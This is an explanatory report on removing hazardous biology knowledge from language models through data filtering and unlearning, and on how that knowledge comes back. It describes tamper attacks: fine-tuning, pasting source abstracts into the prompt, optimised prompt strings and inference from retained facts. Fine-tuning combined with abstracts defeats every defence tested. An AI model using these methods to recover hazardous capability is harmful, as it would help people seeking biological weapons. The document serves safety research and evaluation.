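OpenAI has been the most explicit about filtering hazardous science. Its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that the company used classifiers to screen out several kinds of harmful data, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material. OpenAI called this "an additional layer of defense" and said that most of the effective safety work happens after pretraining, because filtering alone cannot address harms that depend on context. It reused these filters for gpt-oss, focusing on hazardous biosecurity knowledge. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), it also roughly halved the weight of several biology datasets in training.

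OpenAI's descriptions of later models are vaguer. For GPT-5, it mentions "rigorous filtering" and classifiers against harmful or sensitive content, giving sexual material involving minors as an example. *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI's disclosure under the EU's AI Act, reports training on more than 10 trillion tokens of text "filtered for quality and safety". It does not mention chemical or biological weapons or give figures for how much the filters removed.

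Other developers have published similarly brief statements. Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of open-weight models, mentions "considerable safety filtering" of the pretraining data. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developers filtered out personal data and sexually explicit or other "not safe for work" content, and plan to add detection tailored to individual harms in future training. For Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, Anthropic mentions "data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification", almost the same words it used for Claude Opus 4 in 2025. It is unclear whether "classification" includes a filter for weapons-related material.

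Anthropic has disclosed much more about one experiment. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a small classifier to score every document in a training set and removed those above a threshold. They trained pairs of models from scratch, with and without the filter, on the same number of examples. Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. The researchers call this a 33% reduction because the margin above the 25% chance level fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. They found no significant loss in general knowledge, science, code or prose at that threshold.

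The unfiltered model knew little, so the experiment is weak evidence about today's much more knowledgeable models. It also showed that a filter is hard to judge in advance. A classifier built on the far larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet performed best on synthetic test documents, but when the researchers added it as a second check on real training data, the resulting model scored slightly higher on the hazardous questions than an unfiltered model.

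No comparable account exists for the models companies had deployed when O'Brien and colleagues surveyed developers' statements in 2025. Several companies mentioned filtering for harmful content, but none gave precise details of what they removed, how much, how they did it, or how they checked the result. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a co-author of that study, told Fortune (2025) that companies are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining because of competition and copyright risk. This secrecy makes it hard to say why one model is less dangerous than another. In *Claude Opus 5*, a commentary on that model's system card, Zvi Mowshowitz attributes part of the model's relative weakness in cyberattacks and biological threats to Anthropic avoiding relevant training. That could mean Anthropic removed documents, or only that it gave the model less practice at such tasks.

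## The case for removing skills rather than facts

Giving a model less practice at dangerous tasks differs from removing documents because it targets skills rather than facts. A fact is something a model can recall, such as the temperature at which a cell culture grows. A skill is the ability to do a kind of task, such as working out why the culture died.

Removing facts from a model is a weak safeguard because people can look them up or paste them into a prompt. The argument for removing skills instead is that a model also contributes know-how. It can plan a project, adapt a published procedure to the equipment at hand and work out why an attempt failed. Suppose a user pastes in a paper describing a procedure that has just failed in their laboratory. If the model lacks the skill to find the fault, it can only repeat what the user already has, so supplying the paper does not make it dangerous.

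SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, saw something like this difference when it tested two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The models avoided writing out explicit laboratory protocols, but they supplied search terms for finding existing ones and advice on adapting them. SecureBio's experts also gave one version a set of samples and a research aim and asked it to propose experiments. Its plan largely matched an unpublished study, so the model is unlikely to have remembered it.

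### Know-how in past weapons programmes

Historical research supports the claim that information alone is not enough to build a biological weapon. *Barriers to Bioweapons* (Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012) examined past programmes, including those of the United States and the Soviet Union, and found that gathering the relevant information and expertise did not guarantee success. Success also depended on management, the organisation of the work and the social environment. The same constraints affected smaller efforts, such as South Africa's programme and that of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. Secrecy made the work harder by restricting the spread of knowledge.

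Ouagrham-Gormley's 2014 book of the same title draws on interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists. It explains that living organisms behave unpredictably because they are sensitive to their environment and to handling, which makes specialised knowledge more important. *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, a case study of a former production facility in Kazakhstan, similarly concludes that money, recipes and equipment were not enough. The work also relied on tacit knowledge, the practical expertise that people gain through experience and find hard to write down.

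This history only partly supports removing skills from models. Know-how was scarce, but much of it consisted of manual skill and effective teamwork, which a developer cannot affect by changing a model's weights. George Mason University (2024), summarising a podcast with Ouagrham-Gormley, reports that AI does not overcome this barrier because new tools require new expertise. Models have improved a great deal since then, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that they can provide some kinds of tacit knowledge and help troubleshoot laboratory errors.

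### The Virology Capabilities Test

Jasper Götting and colleagues introduced the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in 2025 to try to measure this kind of knowledge. The original version has 322 questions on practical work such as isolating viruses, growing tissue and troubleshooting experiments. It focuses on methods with both legitimate and harmful uses, and leaves out general molecular biology and openly hazardous material. A typical question describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. According to TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a page that tracks models' scores, the questions test knowledge that is hard to find by searching the web.

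Each question lists between four and ten statements, and a test-taker gets credit only for selecting every true statement and no false ones. Four statements allow 2⁴ = 16 possible selections and ten allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so random guessing earns about 6% at best, much less than on WMDP.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts scored 22.2% when they had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use anything except language models and their colleagues. Novices with ordinary web access scored 5.1%, about what they might have scored by guessing, which is good evidence that the answers are not easy to find with a search engine. Models have done much better on the test. Götting and colleagues reported in 2025 that the leading model had outscored 94% of expert virologists, even within the experts' own specialities.

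Scores have risen since. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* states that GPT-5.5 and its successor both outscored every expert who had taken the test. The highest score in the table below is xAI's own figure from its *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, measured without the model's usual safeguards. The last three rows, from the *Beam Model Technical Report*, cover only the 107 questions without images in a revised version of the test, so they are not directly comparable with the rest.

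| Who took the test | Score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Novices with web access only | 5.1% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Experts with web access | 22.2% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Novices with language models | 27.7% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 48% | TakeOverBench |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.0% | SecureBio |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 54% | SecureBio |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.4% | xAI |
| Experts, revised text-only questions | 21.1% | *Beam Model Technical Report* |
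| Beam, revised text-only questions | 52% | *Beam Model Technical Report* |
| GLM-5.2, revised text-only questions | 56.4% | *Beam Model Technical Report* |

Beam and GLM-5.2 are open-weight models, so anyone can already download a model that outscores experts on these questions. Removing the skill from future models would not change that.

### What a written test shows about practical skill

A high VCT score means that a model can recognise correct advice about a problem described to it, but not that a person following the advice would succeed. Beam's developers note that the test does not directly assess laboratory work or how much a model improves a user's performance. Practising virologists score only about 22%, so they must have practical abilities that the test does not measure. Despite Grok 4.6's high VCT score, xAI concluded from its biological tests that the model would give limited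 help to someone already trained.

Written tests of troubleshooting can also give conflicting results. Between Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6, the VCT score rose from 65.5% to 67.4%, but the score fell from 87.0% to 79.6% on a test in which the model has to identify, in its own words, the most important mistake in a laboratory protocol.

The VCT doesn't separate skills from facts either. SecureBio describes its content as fundamental, tacit and visual knowledge, and a model may have read some of the answers. A private set of questions that OpenAI used to test gpt-oss has the same problem. Answering its tacit-knowledge questions requires contacts in the field or tracking down people who wrote the relevant papers, and only people who have tried the protocol know the answers to its troubleshooting questions. Once someone writes such an answer down, it becomes a fact that a model can memorise and a developer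 can try to remove. In August 2025 every model OpenAI tested on these questions beat the 63% baseline for a strong individual expert, but none beat the 80% that experts reached by consensus.

Zhang and colleagues came closer to measuring what a model adds to a person's abilities. In the written part of their study, ten people without scientific backgrounds alternated between working with several language models and working with only the web. With the models, they outscored the experts on the VCT. Much of the benefit may have come from finding mistakes. The share of answers that corrected a major error rose 37 percentage points with access to models, while the rates of independent research and explanation did not change significantly. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval of 6 to 67 points, and it relies on language models to classify the answers.

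Another result from the same study counts against the argument for skills. On a long virology design task, the researchers gave every novice the key published paper. Those with models scored 53.4% and those without scored 58.2%, which is not a meaningful difference. If models mainly add know-how, their users should have kept an advantage once everyone had the paper. Zhang and colleagues suspect that handing it out changed the task from finding the right literature to reading it. However, they accidentally left out a required part of the instructions to participants, and some models refused to help, so this is weak evidence.

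All these tasks took place on a computer, and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a laboratory trial with novices, suggests that high scores on written tasks may overstate how much a model helps with physical experiments.

### Whether facts and skills are separate

Removing skills instead of facts makes sense only if a developer can tell them apart. Roger thinks the methods he proposes for removing facts would also work on most skills. Writing Python code requires knowing Python's syntax, and writing a recursive function, which calls itself, requires knowing certain patterns. He thought the models of 2024 could not have worked out recursion from scratch. A developer could therefore remove the skill by removing the information it depends on.

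A commenter on Roger's essay replied that memorised facts and learned skills may use different circuits, or groups of connected neurons. No rule helps a model guess a random person's birthday, so it has to store each one separately, whereas a skill applies the same procedure to many cases. Researchers who find the circuit for a skill might be able to edit it directly. The commenter said that they had done so in a few cases, but had not managed it with the circuits that store large collections of unrelated facts. Some skills could therefore be easier to remove precisely than facts are. But removing something as complicated as laboratory troubleshooting would be much harder than editing a simple skill.

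Models seem to handle some functions differently. According to *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026), they retrieve facts through a relatively structured mechanism, while training against toxic language mostly leaves the underlying features in place and teaches the model to bypass them. However, toxicity is a behaviour rather than a skill, and the paper's definition of dangerous knowledge covers both factual and procedural information, so the paper does not settle whether troubleshooting uses its own circuits.

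Most practical skills combine specific knowledge with general reasoning. To find out why a cell culture died, a biologist needs to know what contamination looks like and how to rule out causes one by one. Removing the general method of ruling out causes would also make a model worse at debugging software or explaining why a boiler has stopped working. Removing the specific knowledge amounts to removing facts on a larger scale.

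Skills may still be harder to restore through the prompt than single facts, because some of what an experienced virologist knows has never been written down. If so, the effect of removing them would last longer, provided that the model cannot fill the gap with general reasoning.

### The dual-use objection

The main objection to removing skills is that almost all of them are dual-use, serving both good and bad purposes. A model needs a deep understanding of software vulnerabilities to write secure code, and an attacker can use that understanding too. A model that can diagnose patients and choose the right treatment knows enough biology to help a poisoner. Organic chemistry is as useful for making toxic compounds as for developing drugs. The understanding of emotions that lets a model comfort someone in a crisis could also help it manipulate them. Even following instructions accurately is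 dual-use, since it makes a model more useful to everyone, including criminals.

Critics conclude that unlearning cannot remove dangerous abilities while keeping benign ones, although it may still suit private data and other rare, isolated facts. Developers' experience supports them in cybersecurity, where xAI says that greater coding ability brings greater defensive and offensive ability unless safeguards limit it. The same problem arises in biology, where the VCT covers methods that legitimate virologists use. A model that could no longer answer the test's questions might be less dangerous, but it would be much less useful to a vaccine laboratory.

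Removing facts can do similar damage, as RMU did to introductory virology, but the problem is worse for skills. A developer can sometimes identify a fact that only someone making a weapon would need, but that person troubleshoots in much the same way as any other virologist. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that hazardous and benign tasks share vocabulary and reasoning pathways, so unlearning one changes weights that the other also uses. Filtering is no more precise, since leaving a dual-use concept out of the training data also removes its benign uses, as *ConceptGuard* (2026) notes.

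The objection is weaker where few people need the skill. Most users never ask a chatbot to troubleshoot a viral culture, so a developer could remove that ability from the public model and keep it in a version for vetted laboratories, as GRAM's design would allow. This would be much harder in cybersecurity, because ordinary programmers need to write secure code.

### Skills narrow enough to isolate

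Supporters of removing skills can also reply that some skills are narrow enough to isolate. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes ToolDelete, a method that Cheng and Amiri designed to remove a model's ability to use a particular tool. This ability is easy to define and test, and it can be removed without affecting the model's use of other tools. But a user might restore it by pasting the tool's manual into the prompt. Using a niche programming language is another narrow skill, which the GRAM researchers could separate from general ability in small models.

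A skill is worth removing only if legitimate users seldom need it, testers can measure it separately from related skills, and the model cannot rebuild it from its other abilities or from a few pages of explanation. Many dangerous skills would probably fail the last condition.

One candidate for removal is the ability to design genetic sequences that evade the screening DNA manufacturers use to catch dangerous orders. Few people have a legitimate need for it except those who test the screening, and SecureBio already measures it as a separate task. A version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards usually evaded one commercial screening algorithm, using a known method that would be inconvenient in practice. The task combines sequence design, programming and knowledge of how screening works, which all have legitimate uses, and a model that kept those abilities could probably learn to combine them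 again.

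## Whether a document in the prompt restores removed knowledge

A user can try to restore removed knowledge by pasting a document that contains it into the prompt. Shumailov and colleagues argued, without experiments, that this should work on any model that learns well from its prompt. Later experiments support their argument for models whose developers filtered the training data. The results for unlearning are mixed, because several methods leave a model unable to use the removed knowledge even when the prompt states it.

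### Filtered models with and without the text

O'Brien and colleagues ran the most thorough experiment on filtering, training a family of models from scratch. Each has 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion were general web text, and the last 50 billion included a larger share of scientific and instructional material. One model was trained on all the data and the others on filtered versions for the same number of tokens, so any difference in their knowledge should come from the filter.

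To build the filter, the researchers had a larger language model, Llama 3.3 70B, extract a blocklist of about 6,000 key terms from the 24,453 papers in WMDP's biology forget set. The filter flagged any document containing two or more of these terms. The strong version discarded every flagged document, which removed about 8% of the main training data and 9% of the data for the final training stage. The weak version did the same with the main data, but in the final stage it kept flagged documents that a small classifier, trained to tell hazardous biology from other text, judged harmless. It therefore removed only 5% of the data for that stage. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

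The table below gives closed-book scores, for which the models had no passage to consult, from EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered* model card. The multiple-choice column leaves out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In the next column, the researchers scored each possible answer separately. Guessing scores 25% on every test shown.

| Model | Hazardous biology, multiple choice | Hazardous biology, answers scored separately | General knowledge (MMLU) |
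|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Unfiltered, with circuit breaking | 29.5% | 29.1% | 43.6% |
| Weak filter, with circuit breaking | 25.5% | 26.8% | 41.5% |

Filtering brought the models' scores close to chance when they could not compare answers, and it barely reduced their general knowledge. But even the unfiltered model did not know much. The researchers had stopped adding training data once it reached 50% on the full WMDP biology test, so these results do not show how well filtering would work for a model that had learned far more.

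The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on the forget-set papers, which had also supplied the blocklist. The attack ran for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, which took 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors. Every model's score rose, but the filtered models remained noticeably below the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking on its own failed after a small amount of this training. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid it, although the same articles did not raise the filtered models' biology scores.

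O'Brien and colleagues call this tamper resistance and do not expect a filter to withstand unlimited training on good data. They think an attacker would find it harder to collect suitable text than to train for longer, since someone who can run 100 steps can probably run 10,000. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) report in *DETER* that they made an attacker need more text by filtering the training data and also interrupting ordinary training with gradient ascent on medical text. To match an unfiltered model's predictions, an attacker using their one-billion-weight model needed over 20 times as many tokens from PubMed, a database of medical papers, as after filtering alone.

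An attacker with a relevant paper may be able to put it in the prompt instead of fine-tuning the model. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts from the forget set and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each. The aim was a question that an expert could answer without the abstract, and that a non-expert would find hard without it but trivial with it. The models answered every question twice, first closed-book and then open-book, with the abstract in the prompt.

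Filtered models scored near chance closed-book, but almost as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included an abstract. The small remaining gap may mean that the unfiltered model was combining the abstract with knowledge from its training. A single abstract nearly closed the gap here, while ten thousand steps of fine-tuning had not closed it on the WMDP questions. This comparison is a little unfair to filtering, because each abstract contained the answer to its question and the fine-tuning papers only covered the same subjects as the test. But an attacker with the right paper would have the same advantage.

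Circuit breaking did much better on the open-book test. Because it also scrambles hazardous biology that comes from the prompt, models with both filtering and circuit breaking still failed questions whose answers were in front of them. The researchers then combined the two attacks by fine-tuning the models and giving them the abstracts. No defence withstood the combination. Filtering would have stopped fine-tuning alone, but the abstracts supplied the missing knowledge, and fine-tuning disabled the circuit breaking that would have kept the models from using it.

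Other research suggests that models can lose memorised facts without losing the ability to read. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes models trained on anonymised text so that they would memorise few facts. A Llama model with three billion weights scored 3.8% on a test of factual recall after this training, against 40.3% for the same model trained on ordinary text. When a question came with a passage, the anonymised models' confidence matched their accuracy more closely, with the gap on one standard measure falling from 0.128 to 0.091.

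All these models are small, but large ones also rely on supplied text where their training has left gaps. *Knowledge before Reasoning* (2026) tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and three other reasoning models on 1,349 questions about how to classify enzymes. Every model did very badly closed-book, even with its chain of thought switched on. In the open-book tests, the models' scores at the most detailed level of classification were nearly always within six percentage points of one another, so having the information mattered more than which model used it. Nobody had removed this knowledge on purpose, but a document would presumably help just as much if someone had.

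### Unlearned models that cannot use what they read

Unlearning can also impair a model's ability to use a removed fact when the prompt supplies it. In *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2026) tested this ability, which they call contextual utility, with TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about invented authors. Because the authors do not exist, a model can learn about them only from the researchers' fine-tuning. The team fine-tuned two models, Gemma-2B-IT and Qwen3-8B, on the author profiles and applied six unlearning methods to 5% of them. They then asked about the removed authors with and without the correct answer in the prompt, and another language model graded the replies from 0 to 1.

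All six methods reduced contextual utility on Gemma, by between 15.5% and 100%. On Qwen, five of them reduced it by between 13.4% and 100%, while UNDIAL kept a score of 0.97. Of the six, RMU best suppressed recall without harming other knowledge, but it almost eliminated the models' use of supplied facts, with scores of 0.00 on Gemma and 0.05 on Qwen.

The methods failed in different ways. In one example, Gemma was asked where an author called Hina Ameen grew up, and the prompt contained the answer, Karachi. After treatment with RMU, Gemma repeated a meaningless syllable. After negative preference optimisation (NPO), which trains a model to make the answers it should forget less likely, it wrote fluently that Ameen grew up in Tokyo. The fluent mistake is probably worse for an ordinary user, who might not notice it.

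Most of these methods penalise the model for producing the forgotten content. Peng and colleagues suggest that the penalty also affects the same words when they appear in a passage. UNDIAL trains the model towards altered answers, which may explain why it did less damage. It also removed less of the targeted knowledge. Without a passage, Qwen scored 0.38 on the forgotten authors after UNDIAL, against 0.14 after NPO and zero after RMU.

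The researchers repaired the damage by adding a term to the training objective. Unlearning methods usually combine a forget term with a retain term, and the new objective, which training makes as small as possible, is

−λ₁ × (loss on the forget set) + λ₂ × (loss on the retain set) + λ₃ × C

A model's loss is high when it predicts the training text badly, so the minus sign rewards bad predictions on the forget set. The three λs are weights that the developer chooses. C covers questions about forgotten material that come with the right passage:

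C = average over these questions of KL(new model's predictions ‖ original model's predictions)

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they match. The new model therefore has to respond as the original did when the passage is present, while the forget term still penalizes it for answering without the passage.

With this term, RMU's contextual score rose from 0.00 to 0.99 on Gemma and from 0.05 to 0.97 on Qwen. NPO and UNDIAL ended with scores between 0.95 and 0.98. General performance hardly changed. Forgetting became slightly weaker with NPO, whose score without a passage rose by 0.06 on both models. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that developers may have to trade some forgetting for better use of documents. The repair also worked in one example with a reworded passage and in another where the model had to assemble an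 author's full name from separate clues. Noisy or contradictory passages lowered the scores, but the repaired models still did much better than the unrepaired ones.

The facts were invented and learned in fine-tuning, so the exact percentages may not carry over to hazardous knowledge from pretraining. But the results do show that a model that fails to recall a fact can still use it when the prompt supplies it, and that developers have some control over whether it does.

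### A defect for private records, a safeguard for hazardous material

Whether a developer should want this ability depends on why it removed the knowledge. Peng and colleagues are concerned with private and copyrighted material. Suppose a company erases a patient's medical history from a model at the patient's request, and the patient later pastes in a letter from their doctor and asks what it means. The request concerned what the company had stored, and the patient has now chosen to share the letter. Answering with gibberish would protect nobody's privacy and would fail the patient the erasure was meant to help.

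When the removed knowledge is hazardous, the person supplying the document may be the one the developer wants to stop. A model that breaks down when given a paper about making a pathogen more dangerous can't help that person with the paper's difficult passages. Peng and colleagues limit their method to content that people may legitimately use, and a developer worried about weapons would have good reason to leave out the extra term.

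If a model's weights make it break down on everything about virology, it will break down for approved virologists too. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted users a separate database of sensitive papers, but this works only if the model can read them. A developer who wanted both the database and circuit breaking would need to serve trusted users a version of the model without circuit breaking.

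The safeguard is also weakest in open-weight models, where developers most need it, because a user can fine-tune away the disruption before pasting in the paper. Filtering withstands more fine-tuning but does not stop the model from using a document in the prompt. Neither method therefore gives lasting protection against someone who has the right document and can fine-tune the model.

### Worked questions that do not contain the answer

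A prompt can also bring back removed knowledge without stating it. In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2027) introduced WMDP++, an extension of WMDP that tests for this. They placed solved questions before each test question and varied how closely these related to the hazardous material. Some were school and college biology questions from MMLU, and others were harmless questions on neighbouring topics. The closest were other questions from the hazardous test, used to imitate a user who already knows part of the subject and wants to learn more.

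They compared five unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B and Zephyr-7B: RMU, NPO, SimNPO, OrthoGrad and ELM. SimNPO is a simplified NPO. OrthoGrad adjusts its forgetting steps so that they interfere less with retained knowledge, and ELM steers a model away from words an expert on the subject would typically use. The table gives accuracy on the hazardous biology questions.

| Model and method | No examples | School and college biology | Neighbouring topics | Hazardous test |
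|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 69.1% | 67.6% | 70.2% | 70.9% |
| with RMU | 25.0% | 24.7% | 24.7% | 24.7% |
| with ELM | 33.2% | 39.1% | 34.3% | 29.6% |
| with NPO | 29.5% | 26.5% | 25.7% | 24.7% |
| with SimNPO | 26.1% | 24.7% | 24.7% | 24.7% |
| with OrthoGrad | 27.4% | 24.8% | 24.7% | 24.7% |
| Zephyr-7B, original | 65.9% | 63.6% | 64.2% | 65.0% |
| with RMU | 31.7% | 28.6% | 24.4% | 24.9% |
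| with ELM | 26.6% | 55.8% | 47.1% | 39.7% |
| with NPO | 25.3% | 24.7% | 24.7% | 24.7% |
| with SimNPO | 45.6% | 26.7% | 26.8% | 26.6% |
| with OrthoGrad | 30.7% | 28.8% | 26.6% | 26.6% |

Solved questions in the prompt improved accuracy only with ELM. With every other method, they left accuracy unchanged or lowered it. With ELM, the examples furthest from the hazardous material helped most on both models. School biology examples may have led the model to answer correctly without triggering the suppression, while hazardous examples may have triggered it before the model reached the question.

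Many of these stable scores are almost identical across methods, at either 24.67% or 24.74% before rounding, a difference of one correct answer on a test of 1,273 questions. The models most likely gave the same letter for every question. If so, the examples had broken their ability to take a multiple-choice test, and the scores are weak evidence of what they still knew.

Diamant and colleagues recovered much of the knowledge with a stronger attack, an automated search for a string of text to put before each question. The search needs access to the model's weights. On Llama-3-8B, the right string raised accuracy to 62.5% after unlearning with OrthoGrad, 60.1% with SimNPO and 54.2% with NPO. All three had stayed near chance when the prompt contained solved questions. A failed attempt to restore knowledge through the prompt is therefore poor evidence that the knowledge is gone.

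On Llama-3-8B, RMU withstood the same search, which reached only 28.1%. But accuracy on the harmless neighbouring questions fell from 100% to 26%, and the MMLU score fell from 60.1% to 40.2%. The researchers had chosen these RMU settings themselves, and gentler ones might have done less damage. For Zephyr-7B they used the version released by RMU's creators, and accuracy on the neighbouring questions still fell from 98% to 47%, though its MMLU score barely changed.

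Only 100 of the neighbouring questions cover biology. GPT-5.2 wrote the questions and other language models checked them, because human experts would have needed too much time. Diamant and colleagues describe them as expert-level, but the original Llama-3-8B got every one right while scoring 69% on the hazardous test, so they are probably easier than intended or contain clues. This makes RMU's result look worse, since the model could no longer answer questions that had been very easy for it.

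### Reading, jogging and extending

A prompt can raise an unlearned or filtered model's score in three ways, which these experiments don't fully separate. The prompt may contain the answer, as in O'Brien and colleagues' open-book test and most of Peng and colleagues' questions. It may help the model recall knowledge that is still in its weights, as the solved questions seem to have done with ELM. Or the model may apply the supplied material to a new problem whose answer is neither in the prompt nor in its weights.

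Extending is the only case in which the model adds something that was in neither its memory nor the document. Someone who pastes in an abstract and gets back a fact from it already had that fact, although the model may still save them time or explain a difficult sentence. A user can learn something new from jogging, but only if the removal was incomplete, so a better removal method could prevent it. A user can also learn something new from extending, even if the model never saw the hazardous data. The misuse that Shumailov and colleagues worry about depends mostly on this ability, which the open-book test does not measure.

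To tell the three apart, researchers can first check whether the prompt contains the answer. If it does, the model may simply be taking the answer from the prompt. If it doesn't, they can give the same prompt to a model that never trained on the material. A prompt that helps only the unlearned model is probably helping it recover knowledge it still has. If both models improve, the prompt must be giving them new information, though this may be no more than how to take the test. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models suit this comparison. They resist prompts containing sample questions, as expected of models with little knowledge to recover.

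No standard measure exists for how much a prompt brings back. One simple option, introduced here and not taken from any of these studies, is a recovery fraction:

recovery fraction = (U₁ − U₀) ÷ (M₀ − U₀)

U₀ is the unlearned model's score without the added text, U₁ is its score with that text, and M₀ is the original model's score without it. A value of 0 means the text restored nothing, and 1 means it restored everything the method removed. The value is negative if the text lowers the unlearned model's score, and it can exceed 1 if the text contains facts missing from the original model.

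Zephyr-7B originally scored 65.9%. Unlearning with ELM reduced this to 26.6%, and solved questions from school and college biology raised it back to 55.8%. The recovery fraction is therefore (55.8 − 26.6) ÷ (65.9 − 26.6), or about 0.74. Questions on neighbouring topics give 0.52, and questions from the hazardous test give 0.33.

Some of this recovery may not be knowledge of hazardous biology. A model that always chose the longest answer would score 46%, a recovery fraction of about 0.49. The fraction for school and college biology is well above that, so at least some real knowledge probably returned, but the other two fractions could be due almost entirely to clues such as answer length.

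The results on the harmless questions are clearer evidence that solved examples help the model recover knowledge it already has. ELM had lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on neighbouring biology from 98% to 28%. Putting solved examples from the same set in the prompt raised it to 93%, and even examples from the hazardous test raised it to 77%. A few solved questions could hardly have taught the model that much biology, so most of it must still have been in the weights.

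### Learning a language from a grammar book

Extending is the hardest of the three to test because researchers have to be sure that the model had not already learned the material. If a model was trained only on old text, they have some assurance that it had not learned about later discoveries. They have similar assurance with Kalamang, a language of eastern Indonesia, because it has fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence online.

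Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book*, gave language models a Kalamang word list, a small collection of translated sentences and material from a grammar of the language. The models then had to translate sentences that were not in this material. The best models did moderately well, though not as well as a person who had learned from the same sources. The models could not copy the translations and had seen almost no Kalamang in training, so they must have generalized from the material in the prompt.

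A later study, *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2025), disputes how much the models learned from the book's explanations of grammar. It separated the explanations from the book's example sentences and found that almost all the benefit came from the examples, which paired Kalamang sentences with translations.

If the same is true of hazardous subjects, a document of solved cases would restore more ability than one that explains general principles, and it would help less as the user's problem became less like those cases. A developer could then gain more by keeping detailed worked examples out of circulation than by doing the same with textbooks. But imitating examples may help more with translation than with laboratory work, and the models in both studies date from 2023 and 2024. Models that reason at length before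 answering may be better at applying a rule they have just read.

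## Whether removed facts can be inferred from the facts that remain

Suppose facts A and B together imply C, and a developer removes only C from a model's weights. If the model can reason, it may work C out from A and B without a user pasting in a document. To prevent this, the developer has to remove A or B as well, disable the model's ability to draw inferences, or block this one inference and leave the rest of its reasoning alone.

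Removing A or B takes away knowledge that the developer wanted to keep. For example, a model could lose the concept of stripes so that it cannot reconstruct the concept of a tiger. If A follows from other facts, some of those must be removed too.

Disabling inference would stop a model from recovering removed facts, but a model that could not combine facts would be nearly useless. Blocking a single inference could keep the model useful, but it is difficult because neural networks tend to learn simple rules, and "combine any facts except these two" is not a simple rule. Training might teach the model to avoid only the questions it practised on, so that a reworded question or a little fine-tuning brings the fact back. Or it might damage the model's reasoning in general.

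This dilemma matters less for facts that cannot be inferred from anything else in the weights, such as a stranger's date of birth or, perhaps, many of the virology results that Roger thought would be hard to rediscover.

### Deep unlearning

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, worked out what it would take to remove a fact along with enough of its premises. They start with K, the set of facts a model knows, and R, a set of logical rules. The deductive closure Ω(K, R) contains every fact in K and everything that the rules can derive from them, however many steps it takes. If an unlearning method removes the set of facts U, it deeply unlearns a target fact k when

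k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R)

If a method removes the target fact but someone can still derive it by applying the rules to the remaining facts, the unlearning is superficial.

A small family, adapted from the paper, shows the difference. Suppose a model knows four facts:

- Child: Camila's child is Wyatt.
- Mother: Wyatt's mother is Camila.
- Father: Wyatt's father is Xavier.
- Husband: Camila's husband is Xavier.

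There are two rules. If someone's mother is Camila, that person is Camila's child. If someone's father is Camila's husband, that person is also Camila's child. (The second rule ignores stepchildren, but the paper uses it too.)

The developer wants to remove the child fact. Removing it alone is superficial, because the mother fact implies it. Removing the mother fact as well is not enough, because the father and husband facts together imply the child fact. The developer also has to remove either the father fact or the husband fact.

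That gives two minimal sets of facts to remove: the child and mother facts, plus either the father fact or the husband fact. A set is minimal if putting any one of its facts back would make the target deducible again. Removing all four facts would also work, but it would remove one more than necessary.

Minimal sets of facts to remove can differ in size. Suppose the model also knows that Xavier's wife is Camila, and can infer from this that Camila's husband is Xavier. Removing the child, mother and father facts still works. A developer who would rather keep the father fact now has to remove both the husband and wife facts instead, for a total of four. In the researchers' data, deeply unlearning one fact can require removing more than ten.

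Wu and colleagues score a method on two measures. Recall is the share of a minimal set that the method removed, using whichever minimal set gives the highest share:

recall = maximum over minimal sets M of |U ∩ M| ÷ |M|

Accuracy is the share of facts outside that set that the model retains. A method that removed only the child and mother facts in the first example would have a recall of 2/3, but the target could still be deduced. Only a recall of 1 amounts to deep unlearning, so even a recall of 0.8 can leave the target deducible.

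### What it costs to remove the premises

To measure these scores, the researchers invented 100 people and wrote 400 facts about their family relationships and 300 about their birth years, birthplaces and jobs. Forty-eight rules connect the family facts. The researchers fine-tuned four models, ranging from 1.3 billion to 8 billion weights, on all 700 facts, then tried to remove 55 of the family facts, one at a time.

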